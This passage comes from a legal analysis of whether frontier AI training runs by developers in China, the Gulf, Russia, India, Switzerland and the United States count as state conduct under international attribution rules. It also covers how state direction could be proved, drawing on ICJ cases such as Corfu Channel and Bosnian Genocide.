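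B's party committee is not necessarily a state organ. If every party organisation were one, well over a million committees of company employees would be part of the Chinese state, and whatever they did in that capacity would be China's conduct, including study sessions and union work that have little to do with governing. A court would more plausibly treat the central leadership as a state organ and a company committee as a body that might pass on orders. The complaining state would then have to trace an order to a party body that exercises state power.

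Attributing a party order to the state may not be hard in practice, because senior officials often hold party and state posts at the same time. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is both a state office and a party office, with a different name for each role. China would struggle to argue that an order from the regulator's director came only from the party.

### Special management shares

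A special management share, or golden share, is a small state holding with unusual rights. According to von Carnap, these rights can include appointing a director, vetoing certain decisions, censoring content, or securing access to media licences, though the details are often unclear.

The best-known case is ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Chinese video app Douyin. Reuters reported in August 2021 that a company owned by three state bodies had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary that April and could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. One of the three owners was a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration. ByteDance has said the arrangement concerns licences for its Chinese services and does not affect TikTok. In January 2023, a company set up by the same fund bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a subsidiary in Alibaba's digital media business, and a new director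 joined the board.

Such a share can give the state far more influence than 1% of the votes would. But it is poor evidence of complete dependence, because the other shareholders still provide the money and the managers still run the business. It also does not give the company governmental authority, since the rights belong to the shareholder. If the state's director used those rights to remove a video, the removal might be the state's conduct under Article 8, but that would not show that the training of a model was also state conduct.

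The kind of right the state holds also matters. A veto lets officials stop a training run but not start one, so choosing not to use it only permits the run, which is weak evidence of control. The right to appoint a director gives the state a vote and access to information. Under the Company Law, however, the director owes loyalty and diligence to the company, so a vote for a larger model could be an ordinary business judgement. To show state control instead, a claimant would need evidence that officials told the director how to vote and that the vote, or fear of the officials behind it, determined the outcome.

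The state's shares at ByteDance and Alibaba are also in particular subsidiaries. If another company in the group trains the models, the claimant has to show how a director of a media subsidiary could influence that company's decisions. B is a simpler case because the state's share is in the developer itself.

### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies seek the necessary help. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates the verb in Article 14 as "demand". The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* uses "request",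 and adds that the agencies must be acting within their proper authority.

Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese policing, reads the law broadly. The law does not define intelligence work, but ties it to a concept of national security that can include economic and technological matters. It does not give people a right to refuse. Officials may detain anyone who obstructs intelligence work, and the law does not distinguish obstruction from merely failing to help.

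The text also supports a narrower reading, under which companies must answer specific and lawful requests but have no general duty to spy. The duty to help applies only in accordance with the law, and other provisions require the agencies to respect legitimate rights, forbid them to exceed their powers and allow complaints against them. Article 11 describes the information the agencies should gather as information about foreign-linked threats to national security. The penalties are for obstruction, so a company that declines to help might not be punishable.

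The drafting history is ambiguous. A draft of May 2017 listed enterprises among those with a duty to help, but the final law refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner treats the change as a concession of unclear practical value. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, thinks lawmakers chose the broad word to include every kind of organisation. Carlsson's reading is more convincing, because a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense. Carlsson also argues that power relations and custom make it hard for people and companies to refuse the authorities, and that the law merely confirmed these.

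This disagreement has a limited effect on attribution. If an intelligence officer orders B to train a model and B obeys, the training run is the state's conduct under Article 8, even if Chinese law did not entitle the officer to give the order. If no official asks for the run, it is B's own conduct, even on Tanner's reading. The law is mainly useful as evidence of how much choice B had. For example, an officer's polite request looks more like an instruction if B's managers could expect to be detained for declining it.

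The duty to help does not show that a company is completely dependent on the state. According to Carlsson, the duty also applies to foreign companies' branches in China, and a German carmaker's Chinese branch is clearly not a Chinese state organ. The duty also does not give a company governmental authority, because having to assist an agency does not confer the agency's powers.

Two lesser-known provisions could matter more. Article 12 allows the agencies to entrust work to organisations. If an agency used it to give B an intelligence task that included training a model, a claimant could cite both the statute and the assignment to support a case under Article 5. Article 17 allows officers to requisition communication tools, sites and buildings. If officers took over a data centre and trained a model there themselves, the training would be state conduct under Article 4, even if the data centre's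 owner was independent of the state.

### Money, military buyers and official guidance

State investment in Chinese AI often comes from several places at once. In March 2025, state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all announced investments in Zhipu, a Beijing developer. Even added together, these stakes would at most show general control, and the three cities may want different things from Zhipu because they are competing to attract it. *Arbitrating attribution* (Hailes, 2026) criticises investment tribunals for applying the attribution rules to general conduct. A claimant would make the same mistake by treating Zhipu's training runs as state conduct just because state-owned investors hold shares in the company.

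Military procurement records can also be misleading. In June 2025, Reuters reported an American official's claim that DeepSeek, a private developer in Hangzhou, was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and its suppliers. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a contractor can build one into a military system without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. A mention in a tender therefore does not show that the army commissioned the model. A contract with DeepSeek for a new model of a stated size would be much better evidence of that.

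Officials have also reportedly given AI companies more direct instructions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's AI chips. In January 2026, the commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore.

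These are acts of the Chinese state, and they show that it can influence decisions worth billions of dollars, but they do not make the companies' training of AI models state conduct. A company that cancels a chip order because a regulator told it to is acting on a state instruction, but that instruction does not extend to training. Restrictions on travel and foreign sales keep people and technology in China without determining what the companies do with them. Control of the chip supply would matter only if officials used it to decide which training runs went ahead.

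In one reported episode, official involvement came closer to the training itself. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's after the success of its R1 model. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia's for training. Encouragement is not an instruction, and the choice of chip does not determine whether a training run happens or how large it is. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia also suggests that it could put results before official preferences, though officials may have accepted that Huawei's chips did not work.

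### State enterprises, laboratories and private companies

Chinese developers differ in ownership and legal form, so the tests would not give the same result for all of them. The table shows the likely result for each developer if it trained a model above the invented treaty's threshold without giving notice, assuming China had joined the treaty.

| Developer | Main tie to the state | Likely result |
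|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, a state-owned telecoms group that trains its own models | State ownership, with a party committee that discusses major decisions | Not the state's without proof that officials directed the run |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with city government backing | Public funding and a public research mission | The state's if the laboratory is an organ, otherwise only if officials directed the run |
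| DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund | Official guidance | Not the state's without an instruction for the run |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Regulation, party committees and special management shares in subsidiaries | Not the state's without an instruction for the run |

China Telecom looks the most like an arm of the state. A government agency writes a solely state-owned company's articles of association, appoints most of its directors and decides on mergers. But a private parent company has much the same powers over its subsidiary, so these powers show little more than general control. China Telecom also sells phone contracts and keeps its own accounts, so it probably has some real independence.

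The party committee is the less ordinary feature. According to Zeng's *Corporate Governance in China*, party organisations dominate the major decisions of state enterprises. Zeng (2026) argues in *From Party Policy to Law* that the revised company law formalised a role they already had. Wang and Tan studied more than 30 state enterprises that had undergone mixed-ownership reform. They also found that the party had expanded its role, but saw a limited separation of power emerging between party and board. Even if China Telecom's party committee approved a training run, the approval would be state conduct only if the committee itself counted as part of the state or was passing on an order from a body that did. Otherwise it would be a decision by one of the group's own internal bodies.

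The main question for the Shanghai laboratory is its legal status. A city government is as much a part of the state as a national ministry, so if Chinese law or practice makes the laboratory a city body, all the training it does in its official capacity is China's conduct. If it is a separate institution that chooses its own research, public money and a public purpose would not be enough to make its training China's conduct. Under the party constitution, a party committee that leads a public institution decides its major issues, which raises the same problem as at China Telecom.

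### Is the corporate form a fiction?

Some scholars think the distinction between state and private companies explains little in China. Milhaupt and Zheng (2014), in *Beyond Ownership*, argue that people who focus on state ownership misunderstand the institutions in which large Chinese companies of every kind develop. A claimant could add that courts offer companies little protection against the party, and that a founder who defies it may lose the business. On this view, a private company is independent only as long as the party allows, so its separate legal personality is a fiction.

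The argument is stronger evidence that the Chinese state can control companies than that it does. Most governments could ruin a domestic company if they ignored their own laws, and China's can do so more easily than many. But a court would ask how far the state had used its power, as with American aid to the contras. Milhaupt and Zheng's thesis can also help China's defence. If ownership is a poor guide to how Chinese companies behave, China Telecom's state shareholder is also weaker evidence of state control.

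There is considerable evidence that these companies follow their own interests. DeepSeek's low prices set off a price war with Alibaba, ByteDance and others in 2024, which would be unusual among departments of a single organisation. In 2021, China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. The fine shows the state's power over Alibaba, but also that Alibaba had been pursuing profit in ways the state disliked. Competition does not rule out state control of a particular act, since a company that competes for customers can still train one model because an official ordered it.

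USALI's *Lifting the Corporate Veil on China's State-Owned Enterprises* (2021), the announcement of a lecture by the international lawyer Freya Baetens, describes the problem as one of lifting the corporate veil, the legal separation between a company and its owners. In principle, the veil would have to be lifted before a home state was responsible for its enterprises' conduct abroad. This description fits the complete dependence test well. Under Article 8, however, a court can attribute one training run to the state and still treat the company as separate in everything else, so a claimant with evidence that the state ordered the run doesn't need to prove that the company's separateness is a fiction.

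### Developer B

On the facts given, B's training run is not state conduct. Private shareholders own 99% of B, the state has one board seat, and nothing suggests that an official or a party body asked for it. The intelligence law would not change this unless an agency had used it to demand the model.

The result would be different if the Cyberspace Administration told B's party secretary that it wanted a model above the threshold, and B's managers trained one because they felt unable to refuse. The secretary would only have passed on the order, and the training run would count as the state's conduct under Article 8. A message that B should "serve the national AI strategy" would be too general for Article 8 to apply.

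Suppose instead that B's chief executive is also its party secretary and makes the decision about the run alone. Holding the party post does not make every business decision a party decision. The complaining state would need evidence that the executive was carrying out a decision from higher up, such as the minutes of a party meeting or a report back to the higher committee.

If B's party committee pressed reluctant managers into a larger training run without instructions from above, the party's legal status would determine whether the state had directed the run. The state would have directed it if every party organisation is a state organ, but if the committee is an internal body of B, the decision was the company's own. A court would probably treat the committee as internal, because it has no governmental powers and nobody with such powers had asked it to act.

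## How would the tests apply in the Gulf, Russia and the United States?

In China, a claimant may have to trace an order through a company's party secretary. The path from the state to the company can be much shorter in the Gulf, where the chair of an AI company may also be the national security adviser or the prime minister. The examples below again assume that each developer makes a run above the invented treaty's threshold without the required notification, and that its home state has joined the treaty.

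### Abu Dhabi

The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council. The emirate of Abu Dhabi set up the council in 2020 and funds it. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). An emirate is part of the state, as a province is, so the council is very probably a state organ. If Abu Dhabi law makes the institute part of the council, Article 4 covers all the institute's training. If the institute is legally separate, the UAE could argue that the institute chooses its own projects, but this would be difficult because the council's job is to steer the emirate's research.

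So far the institute's models have fallen far below the threshold. It trained Falcon 180B, released in 2023, on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than 0.5% of the threshold.

G42, Abu Dhabi's best-known AI company, is harder to classify. Its shareholders include the sovereign fund Mubadala, but also the American investment firm Silver Lake and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat. G42 helped develop the Arabic model Jais, provides cloud services to Abu Dhabi's government and is building a data-centre campus that OpenAI plans to use. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

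A sovereign shareholder and government customers do not make G42 completely dependent on the state. G42 has also responded to American pressure, cutting ties with Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested. If such pressure amounted to control, some of G42's conduct would be attributable to the United States as well as the UAE. The best argument for attribution to the UAE is therefore based on Sheikh Tahnoon's role in a particular training run.

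He also chairs MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic but does not develop frontier models itself. Its minority stakes do not make those companies' training runs Emirati conduct, any more than Microsoft's stake in G42 makes G42's training runs Microsoft's conduct.

### Saudi Arabia

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who has been prime minister since 2022, launched HUMAIN in May 2025 and chairs it. He also chairs its owner, the Public Investment Fund, which is the Saudi sovereign fund. HUMAIN is tasked with building an AI industry for the kingdom, including data centres, cloud services and Arabic models.

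One of those models, ALLaM, began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency. Under Article 4, the agency's training runs were conduct of the Saudi state. HUMAIN's runs are not automatically state conduct, even if the same engineers work on the same model. A claimant could argue that the company is a device for evading state responsibility, but HUMAIN sells services and has commercial partners, so it has an ordinary business reason to exist.

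The complaining state would find it easier to attribute HUMAIN's conduct to the government than developer A's, because developer A's managers might be two steps removed from their government. One man leads the Saudi government, the fund and HUMAIN. If he orders a run as prime minister, the run counts as state conduct under Article 8. Saudi Arabia would presumably reply that he gave the order as HUMAIN's chair.

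### When an official chairs the company

Even an official's commercial decisions can be state conduct, so the question is which of two jobs the person was doing.

The *Caire* case, in which Mexican officers shot a French national, suggests asking whether the official relied on the status and means the state provided. If Sheikh Tahnoon proposes a large training run to G42's board and the directors approve it, he has used a power that any company chair has. If he obtains chips through talks with another government and releases them to G42 on condition that it trains a particular model, he has used means that came with his public office. He visited Washington in March 2025, when the UAE was seeking American chips, but helping a national industry get chips does not amount to ordering a training run.

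A claimant could object that this makes responsibility depend on which title a ruler chooses to use. G42's managers may not care whether he gives an order as their chair or as national security adviser, since they cannot easily refuse either. His apparent authority therefore favours attribution. But treating everything an official does on a board as state conduct would go too far, because a finance minister who chaired a bank would then make the state a party to every decision the board took.

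It is reasonable to presume that an official who chairs a company acts for the company, unless the official used public powers or resources or was carrying out a government decision. The presumption should be weaker for the Saudi crown prince. He has no superior to give him orders, so a claimant cannot be expected to find a government decision separate from his own. If he told HUMAIN to train a model for the armed forces, it would be artificial to treat the instruction as coming only from the company's chair. *Bayindir*, the case about General Musharraf's personal clearance, offers some support for this view.

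Royal birth does not by itself make someone a state organ. A prince who holds no public post and runs a private laboratory is a private person, unless he passes on a ruler's instructions or exercises public power in practice.

Governments and their funds also describe these relationships differently depending on what suits them. In 2021 the Premier League approved the Public Investment Fund's purchase of a controlling share in Newcastle United after receiving legally binding assurances that the Saudi state would not control the club. But in American litigation over the LIV Golf tour, the fund and its governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, resisted demands for documents by claiming sovereign immunity, stressing that the fund was an instrumentality of the kingdom and its governor a serving minister. The court rejected the claim in 2023 because the dispute arose from commercial activity. Neither position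 settles attribution. American immunity law treats most majority state-owned companies as instrumentalities, a much wider category than organs under Article 4. Still, after relying on its officials' public status in one court, it would be awkward for a government to call them private businessmen in another.

### Russia

The Russian state holds just over half of Sber, the country's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat models. Finance Minister Anton Siluanov became chair of its supervisory board in 2020, and its chief executive, German Gref, is a former economy minister. Sber is very profitable and can pay for its AI work from its own profits. It also carries out official tasks, and it helped prepare Russia's 2019 national AI strategy.

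Sber has private shareholders, competes for customers and keeps its own accounts, so it is unlikely to be a de facto organ even though the state owns a majority stake. Siluanov's position matters more because he is a serving minister, but the claimant would have to show that he was carrying out a government decision about the training run. Russia often gives its representatives on company boards written directives on how to vote. A directive to approve a training run above the threshold would be strong evidence of specific control.

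At the start of 2025, the Kremlin published President Putin's instruction to the government and Sber to develop cooperation with China on AI. Because the head of state instructed Sber by name, a joint research agreement that Sber signed in response could count as Russian conduct under Article 8. A training run would count only if the instruction or a later order called for it, since Sber could cooperate with Chinese researchers without training a large model.

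Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, has no comparable state shareholder. Its Dutch parent agreed in February 2024 to sell the Russian business for about 475 billion roubles, and completed the sale that July. The buyers were Yandex managers, a fund connected to the oil company Lukoil, and several businessmen. The government had to approve the deal and required a discount of at least half, as it does when owners from countries it considers unfriendly leave Russia. These regulatory powers over the sale do not show that officials decide what the new owners do with the company.

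The state had other ways to influence Yandex. In 2019 the company gave a public-interest foundation a golden share, with a say over large shareholdings and over transfers of technology and users' data. Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister, became an adviser to the company in late 2022. But the foundation could mainly just block transactions, and a former minister is no longer a state organ. Yandex may well follow official wishes, but a training run is state conduct only if an official asked for it.

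### Public computing in India and Switzerland

A government can become closely involved in a model without owning its developer, as India's has. In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam AI, a private start-up, to build a large language model for Indian languages, and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. At a typical 40% of their rated speed, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly a fortieth of the threshold.

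If a later programme offered forty times as much computing power for one named model, officials would know that the run was likely to cross the threshold. Sarvam could still argue that it had proposed the model and that the government had merely supported it. The claimant would reply that the government wanted a national model, picked the company to make it and supplied the chips for that purpose, which looks more like recruiting an auxiliary than providing a general subsidy. As with C's contract, much would depend on whether the agreement obliged Sarvam to deliver a model of a stated size.

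ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus model in September 2025. Both universities are federal institutions under public law, with their own legal personality and considerable autonomy. If their status under Swiss law makes them state organs, any training they do in that capacity is conduct of the Swiss state, even if no minister knew about it. Switzerland could answer that research is not a core function of the state and that its universities choose their own projects. China could make much the same argument about the Shanghai laboratory, and a court should weigh the two in the same way.

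### American shareholdings

The United States used to take large shareholdings mainly in emergencies. In August 2025 it agreed to take up to 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9% of the company. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that it had stakes in 40 companies by November 2026 and describes the stakes as bids for control.

The Intel agreement gives the government little control over the company. The Commerce Department has no board seat and no special right to information. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) states that the department must normally vote as the company's board recommends. It may vote freely on a few matters, such as a proposal to end Intel's relationship with the government. The government can also buy more shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. This gives Intel's managers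 a reason to keep the business, but it does not let the government decide what the business makes.

When the US government became Intel's largest shareholder, it gave up some of its contractual means of influencing the company. Much of the money for the stake came from grants that Intel was already due to receive, and the agreement released the company from many of their conditions. An earlier grant of $2.2 billion lost its claw-back and profit-sharing terms, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

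Officials can exert more influence over companies in which the government owns less. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026), by a critic of the government's shareholdings who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, recounts reports that President Trump and the commerce secretary pressed Apple's chief executive to have chips made in Intel's factories when he was at the White House to seek a tariff exemption. If Apple placed an order because it could not realistically refuse, a claimant could argue that the order was state conduct, even though the government owned no stake in Apple.

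The government also has a golden share in U.S. Steel, which it used in 2025 to stop the company from ending production at a plant in Illinois. The veto controlled a specific decision, so continuing production would arguably be conduct under the state's control, but the company's choice of what to sell and to whom would not. Similarly, if the government vetoed the closure of a data centre, it would control whether the machines kept running but not what anyone trained on them.

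### Stakes in OpenAI and other labs

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake, which would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, the talks were at an early stage, might extend to similar stakes in other AI developers, and might need congressional approval. President Trump had confirmed the discussions in June. No agreement appears to have followed by early December.

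OpenAI's motives are in dispute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has presented a government stake in the company as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby (2026) also consider whether the company wants government contracts or a better relationship with the president. If it does, the stake would signal loyalty, much like the party provisions that some private Chinese companies added to their charters. That would show that OpenAI values official favour, but not that officials choose its training runs.

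The terms of a government stake in OpenAI would matter more than its size. If they matched the terms of the government's stake in Intel, the government would have to support OpenAI's board in most votes, so its shares would be weak evidence even of general control. A right to require a model for the government's own use would come much closer to direction than a veto over new models would, and any run that officials ordered under that right would be American conduct.

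### Regulation or direction?

The White House has also tried to influence AI developers without buying shares. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", commits each company to four layers of oversight: internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

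On 3 December the White House announced dates for these commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

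The pledges remain voluntary. The companies agreed to the dates with a government task force that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs.

A state regulates a company when it sets conditions on something the company has decided to do, and directs the company when the state itself decides that the company will do something. The distinction cannot depend on whether the state used a command, because ordinary laws also contain commands. If it did, everyone who obeyed the law, such as a driver who buys compulsory insurance, would be acting on the state's behalf.

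By this distinction, the accord is much closer to regulation. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology" safely, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). No commitment requires a company to train a model or dictates the size of a training run. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation, which also fits its voluntary form.

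A claimant could point out that ordinary regulation applies to a whole industry, whereas here intelligence and other officials agreed deadlines with six named companies. The administration says it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Informal cooperation makes direction easier, because an official who meets the developers regularly can ask for something that no published document mentions. The companies also have reasons to agree, having seen the government's dispute with Anthropic. But even if hiring an auditor counted as acting on the state's instructions, those instructions would cover only the hiring, not the training that the auditor examines.

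The accord could move closer to control. If the task force required its approval before each large run and refused only on safety grounds, it would act as a licensing authority, and the company would still have decided to train the model. If officials used their approval to get a model the government wanted, by asking for a larger run or particular military capabilities, the decision would be partly theirs. Cases in between are difficult because officials in both situations can stop the run and know what they are approving. Courts have good reason to leave room for safety regulation, because if supervising a training run were enough to make it state conduct, the invented treaty would penalise governments for supervising their developers.

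### Ownership and steering compared

The table separates what each state owns from what its officials are known to have steered.

| Developer | Formal tie to the state | Known official steering | Is an unnotified run the state's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII (UAE) | Research arm of a government council | The council steers research | Probably, if it is part of the council |
| G42 (UAE) | Sovereign fund among its shareholders | National security adviser is chair | Only if he or another official used public power to bring about the run |
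| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Sovereign fund is the owner | Prime minister is chair | Not automatically, but yes if he ordered it as head of government |
| Sber (Russia) | State majority | Instruction to cooperate with China | Not without a decision on the run |
| Yandex (Russia) | No known state stake | Official approval of its sale | Not without an instruction |
| Sarvam (India) | Private company in a state programme | Government chose the project and offered chips | Possibly, if the programme required a run that large |
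| ETH Zurich and EPFL (Switzerland) | Federal public-law institutions | None known for particular runs | Yes if they are organs, otherwise not without direction |
| OpenAI (United States) | No known state stake | Safety commitments and defence work | Not without an order for the run or control of it |

State ownership is a misleading guide to whether a developer's conduct counts as state conduct. The Russian state owns a majority of Sber, but there is better evidence that officials shaped a particular model at Sarvam, a private company. The Swiss universities might be state organs, even though their researchers are freer from political direction than the managers of many private companies.

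Political systems still matter as evidence. A request from a Saudi or Russian official may leave a company less choice than the same request from a Swiss official, and a court can consider that when deciding whether the request was an instruction. But the court must then examine American tariffs and threats of blacklisting in the same way. A lawyer who argues that a 1% golden share proves Chinese control of developer B would have to accept that Washington's golden share proves American control of everything U.S. Steel does. In both cases, the share is good evidence of state control only over the decisions that officials used it to change.

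## How could state direction of a secretive firm be proved?

Unless a developer is itself a state organ, the case against its government usually depends on what an official told the company, and the people who know this tend to work for the government or the company. The International Law Commission left questions of proof out of the Articles, so courts have worked out their own approach, mostly in disputes about minelaying, missile attacks and mass killings.

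### Who has to prove what

In international courts, a party that asserts a fact has to prove it. A state that complains about B must therefore prove both that B used more than 10^27 operations to train a model and that the training was the other state's conduct. If the evidence on either point is inconclusive, the complaining state loses.

These points call for different evidence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes between proving whose system carried out a cyber operation, who deployed it and who was in command, and finds that proving one does not prove the others. In the NotPetya attack, for example, forensic evidence pointed to Russian military intelligence, but no public record shows who authorised the attack. That gap matters little when the hackers are themselves intelligence officers, but with a private company like B, the case for state direction depends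 mostly on proving that the state gave the order.

Some writers on hacking would reverse the burden of proof and make the state whose computers launched an attack show it was not responsible. They argue that this state can find out the facts more easily than the victim. Chen and colleagues do not think the law has accepted this reversal. The main objection in an AI case is that B's government would have to prove a negative, namely that none of its officials ever gave B an order.

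### How much proof is enough

Lawyers generally distinguish four standards of proof, from the lowest to the highest:

- Prima facie evidence establishes a fact if the other side does not rebut it.
- A preponderance of evidence makes the fact more likely than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes it highly probable.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no room for a rational doubt.

The International Court of Justice has not committed itself to a single standard of proof. Its Statute and Rules do not mention the standard, as Farnelli (2022) points out in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*. National practice varies too much to supply one. English judges in civil cases ask which account is more probable, while judges in many continental systems ask whether the evidence has convinced them. Farnelli concludes that the Court has an inherent power to choose the standard,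 and that its choice depends on the gravity of the charge and on whether the other side has offered evidence.

In the Bosnian Genocide case, Bosnia argued for proof on the balance of probabilities because it was alleging the breach of a treaty, while Serbia argued for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice held that charges of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" evidence, both to prove the acts and to attribute them to a state. For the separate charge that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

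A court might well treat a failure to give notice of a training run as an ordinary breach of a reporting duty, which would require less than fully conclusive proof. The complaining state will be tempted to describe the run as a danger to humanity, but the more it does so, the stronger the other government's argument for the highest standard of proof, so it would be wiser to complain about the missing notice.

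### Inference when the other state holds the evidence

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A witness said he had seen the ships take on mines at a Yugoslav port and leave about four days before the explosions. Albania and Yugoslavia had also signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance that July. The International Court of Justice (1949) found that this evidence fell short of the certainty such a grave charge required, and that even a close alliance did not show that the two states had acted together in laying the mines.

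Britain won on the more modest argument that Albania must have known about the mines. The Court held that a state's control of its territory does not shift the burden of proof. But it allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because that control often stops the victim from getting direct evidence. The inferences must still leave no room for reasonable doubt.

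In the Corfu Channel case, the indirect evidence supported the inference that Albania knew about the minefield. Albania had watched the channel so closely that its gunners had fired towards British ships. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and would have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. The Court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers saw and heard it. Albania's later behaviour was also suspicious, since it protested to the United Nations about British minesweeping but not about the minefield.

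The judgment helps a state that complains about B, because B's records and the officials who deal with B are all on the other government's territory. But the Court held Albania responsible because it knew of the mines and failed to warn ships, and a government's knowledge of B's run would not make the run its own conduct under Article 8. Britain's argument closest to a charge of secret direction was connivance, and the Court rejected it.

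### Evidence that only suggests

During the Iran–Iraq war, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms and said it was acting in self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had attacked it first. It relied mainly on a missile that hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* in 1987 and a mine that damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts* in 1988.

The International Court of Justice (2003) found the evidence about the missile weak. The satellite images were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had described the missile's path ten years after the event, in a statement whose English and Arabic texts differed. Shipping publications had blamed Iran, but the Court did not know the basis for their information, and it recalled that widespread reports can all come from one source. An Iranian threat made about three months earlier did not prove that Iran had carried out this attack. A slogan about leading the world in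 AI would be equally weak evidence that a state had ordered a particular run.

The evidence about the mine was better. Searchers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched those of Iranian mines, including some aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and noted that Iraq was laying mines too. In a separate opinion published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2003), Rosalyn Higgins objected that the evidence was weighty "on any test" and that the Court had never said which test it was applying. The objection is fair, because a claimant who does not know the standard of proof cannot tell what evidence was missing.

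Matching serial numbers on B's chips would be weaker still, because they could show only where the chips came from.

### The blacked-out minutes

In Bosnia's case, Serbia produced documents of its Supreme Defence Council, which had commanded the Yugoslav army, with some passages blacked out as military secrets. Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to order full copies, and argued that Serbia's refusal to provide them should reverse the burden of proof on attribution. The Court declined to order the copies, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the Yugoslavia tribunal. Bosnia had also suggested that the Court could draw its own conclusions from the refusal. The Court said it had "not failed to note" this suggestion, but did not say what conclusions, if any, it drew.

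According to IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, some observers blamed Bosnia's lawyers for not pressing harder for the unredacted records. Sakib Softic, who led the legal team, replied that they had asked for them and the Court had refused. In his dissent, Al-Khasawneh regretted how the Court had handled the redactions.

The Court's reason is not very convincing. Bosnia had extensive evidence about the killings and about relations between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs, but this was a poor substitute for records of the meetings at which leaders might have given instructions. A state that complains about B could at least argue that its case is different, since no criminal tribunal has spent ten years collecting evidence about B.

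### What each kind of evidence proves

In the 2007 judgment, the Court also said that it prefers contemporaneous evidence from people with direct knowledge, and statements against the interests of the speaker's own state. It is cautious about material that a party prepared for the case or that comes from a single source. It gave no weight to the charges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's indictments, because they were only one party's allegations, but in principle it accepted the tribunal's findings after a full trial as "highly persuasive", according to a summary by the International Court of Justice. On that approach, an American indictment of a Chinese company's staff would count for little until a court had tried them.

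The table applies this to the evidence a state might gather about an AI developer.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share register | Who owns the company and which shares carry special rights | Whether anyone used those rights |
| Board minutes | Who proposed the run and who changed it | What officials told directors outside the meeting |
| Procurement records | That an agency wanted a certain model | Whether this run was meant to supply it |
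| Chip and power records | Where a large run was possible, and a limit on its size | What the machines were doing and who decided on it |
| Staff secondments | That officials had access to the company and could learn its plans | Whether they gave any orders |
| Leaked files | In the best case, the order itself | Whether the files are genuine and complete |
| Intercepted messages | What an official told a manager at the time | Whether judges can test the recording and its context |
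| Inspection findings | That the run happened and how large it was | Who ordered it, unless inspectors can also question staff and read correspondence |

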